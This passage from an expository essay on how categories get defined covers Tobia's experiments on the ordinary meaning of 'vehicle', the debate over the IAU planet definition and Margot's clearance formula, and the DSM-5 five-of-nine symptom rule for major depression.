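To find a word's ordinary meaning, courts often use dictionaries. Some judges now also search large collections of text to see how people use the word, a method called legal corpus linguistics. Lee and Mouritsen (2021), in *The Corpus and the Critics*, defend it as a remedy for the shortcomings of dictionaries and judges' intuitions. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, tested whether dictionaries or corpus searches match what people think words mean.

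In his main experiment on "vehicle", Tobia asked 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 other people about 25 things, from cars to crutches. One group in each population answered whether each thing was a vehicle. A second group saw a dictionary definition of "vehicle", "a means of carrying or transporting something", but Tobia presented it as the definition of "ailac", a made-up word. A third group saw words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric" and "motor", and sentences from news reports in which "ailac" replaced "vehicle". He used the made-up word so that people would rely on the evidence he gave them and not on what they already knew about vehicles.

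Legal training made little difference to the answers. Among judges, law students and laypeople alike, those who relied on their own understanding split about evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle. The dictionary led people to count too many things as vehicles. Of the judges who used it, 32% counted a pair of crutches, compared with 8% of those who relied on their own understanding. People who used the news reports counted too few. Every judge relying on their own understanding called a bus a vehicle, but only 68% of those using the reports did, and about four-fifths of those using the reports excluded aeroplanes, which most judges consider vehicles. Writers seldom call an aeroplane a vehicle because they have a more specific word for it. Tobia calls it a fallacy to conclude from this that an aeroplane isn't a vehicle.

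A smaller experiment helps to explain the pattern. Tobia asked people how far they agreed that various things were "prototypical" vehicles, and how far they agreed that they were "technically" vehicles. Across ten things, the verdicts from news reports correlated at 0.93 with the "prototypical" ratings, and those from the dictionary correlated at 0.95 with the "technically" ratings. People's own yes-or-no answers correlated at 0.99 with the "technically" ratings and at 0.72 with the "prototypical" ones. This fits the earlier distinction between typicality and membership, because a judge who searches for common uses mainly learns what is typical.

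Tobia estimates that someone who relied only on a dictionary or only on usage data would usually be wrong 20% to 35% of the time, and that 80% to 100% of users would be wrong about the hardest items. These figures depend on what he counted as the right answer. In one version, it was whatever most people in the first group said, so the 32% of judges who excluded buses were mistaken. This is reasonable for buses but less so for canoes. If 51% of people say a canoe is a vehicle, the other 49% count as wrong, although they speak English equally well. Tobia also compares the percentages directly, which avoids this problem, and finds an average gap of 17% to 25%. The methods are still unreliable, but the higher figures come partly from treating divided opinion as if it had a correct answer.

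Tobia acknowledges that judges who use a dictionary also know what the word means, so their real error rate may be different. He thinks judges often have to use the context to choose between a broad and a narrow meaning. A ban on "any and all vehicles" might reasonably cover bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" suggests things more like cars. Even if half the people in a survey counted canoes as vehicles, a judge would still have to decide whether to fine someone for using one.

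### Pluto

Scientists can leave some categories undefined for a long time. As Murphy told The MIT Press Reader, the argument over Pluto revealed that "planet" had no definition. Astronomers needed one after they announced the discovery of Eris in 2005. Eris orbits beyond Neptune and seemed slightly larger than Pluto, so it was hard to justify calling only one of them a planet, and more such objects were likely to exist.

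In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in our solar system is a body that:

1. orbits the Sun;
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape;
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. The union put it in a new category of "dwarf planets", together with Eris and the largest asteroid, Ceres. The vote added no new facts about Pluto, since both sides already agreed about its mass, shape and orbit.

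Critics objected that the definition leaves out the thousands of planets that orbit other stars. They also objected to the word "cleared". Thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit and Pluto crosses Neptune's, so on a literal reading neither Jupiter nor Neptune has cleared its neighbourhood. Alan Stern, who led the first space mission to Pluto, and other planetary scientists have a more basic objection, which is that a body's roundness matters more to their work on mountains, atmospheres and interiors than what else is near its orbit. Their preferred definition would make Pluto a planet again, along with our Moon and many other bodies.

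The astronomer Jean-Luc Margot proposed a way to make the third condition measurable in 2015. For a body that orbits the Sun, his formula is:

score = 807 × mass ÷ distance^(9/8)

Mass is measured in Earth masses, and distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. A body that scores at least 1 has enough mass to clear its orbit during the Sun's lifetime as an ordinary star.

| Body | Score |
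|---|---|
| Jupiter | about 40,000 |
| Earth | about 810 |
| Mars | 54 |
| Ceres | 0.04 |
| Pluto | 0.03 |
| Eris | 0.02 |

Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, and it still scores more than a thousand times as high as Ceres, so Margot could have drawn the line at 0.1 or 50 instead of 1 and got the same eight planets. There is no such gap around the line in the peanut-butter rule, because a manufacturer can make a spread with any percentage of peanuts.

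The gap doesn't resolve Stern's complaint, because it appears only if we measure the ability to clear an orbit. Under the formula, whether an object is a planet also depends on its location. If we moved Mars to about 53 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, its score would fall to 1, and any farther out it would stop being a planet, even though Mars itself would be the same.

In 2024 Margot, Brett Gladman and Tony Yang proposed a simpler test based on mass. A planet would have to orbit one or more stars, brown dwarfs or stellar remnants, and have a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. The lower limit again falls in a gap, between Mercury, at about 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, and Eris, the heaviest known dwarf planet, at about 1.7 × 10²² kilograms. But this gap is in our own solar system, and bodies around other stars could fill it, like Armstrong's imaginary panguens. The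 line would then separate worlds that were nearly alike.

### Five symptoms out of nine

Psychiatrists have to draw a line through a cluster that has no gap in it. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists nine symptoms of major depression. The two core symptoms are depressed mood and loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven are a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. For a diagnosis, a patient must have at least five of the nine during the same two weeks, including at least one core symptom. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with the patient's life, and the doctor has to rule out other causes, such as drugs.

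This rule is like "any three of four", but with an extra condition. To count the qualifying combinations of symptoms, we can take all the ways of having five or more of the nine and subtract those that include neither core symptom.

| Number of symptoms | All combinations | With no core symptom | Qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 21 | 105 |
| 6 | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
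| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **256** | **29** | **227** |

Because the diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms, any two patients who have it must share at least one, but they may share only one. Suppose Anna has depressed mood, weight loss, fatigue, guilt and disturbed sleep. Ben has lost interest in things, is agitated, can't concentrate, thinks about death and also has disturbed sleep. If Anna lies awake all night and Ben sleeps for twelve hours, even the symptom they share is a different complaint. A third patient could have all seven other symptoms and not be diagnosed, because the diagnosis also requires at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood or loss of interest.

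Mark Zimmerman and colleagues (2015) examined 1,566 patients with the diagnosis and found 170 of the 227 possible symptom combinations. The most common combination, all nine symptoms, accounted for about 10% of the patients.

Psychiatrists adopted checklists largely because they could not agree without them. Around 1970, a comparison of New York and London found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia much more readily than British ones, even when they saw similar patients. A shared list lets a doctor explain a diagnosis, and lets researchers in different countries recruit patients by the same standard. A list doesn't guarantee agreement, because doctors still have to judge whether a patient's guilt or fatigue is bad enough to count. When pairs of clinicians separately interviewed the same patients in trials of DSM-5, their agreement about major depression was only 0.28, on a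 scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The five-symptom cutoff is hard to defend as a natural boundary. Kenneth Kendler and Charles Gardner (1998) studied twins and found that people with more symptoms had a higher risk of later depression, with no clear jump at five. Someone with four severe symptoms may need help more than someone with five milder ones. Checklists can also ignore circumstances, which is the problem that worried Fuller. The previous edition of the manual told doctors not to diagnose most people who had lost a loved one in the past two months, even if they had enough symptoms. DSM-5 dropped that exception in 2013, and critics complained that the change would turn ordinary grief into an illness.

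Another criticism is that adding up symptoms treats them as interchangeable signs of one hidden condition. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and others have suggested that the symptoms may instead cause one another. Sleeplessness makes people tired, tired people can't concentrate, and someone who keeps failing at work may begin to feel worthless. Depression would then resemble Boyd's clusters, which are held together by mechanisms without a common essence. Two patients with the same number of symptoms might then need different treatment. A doctor can allow for this by treating Anna's insomnia first, whatever her total, but an insurer that pays only for patients with a diagnosis still needs the total.
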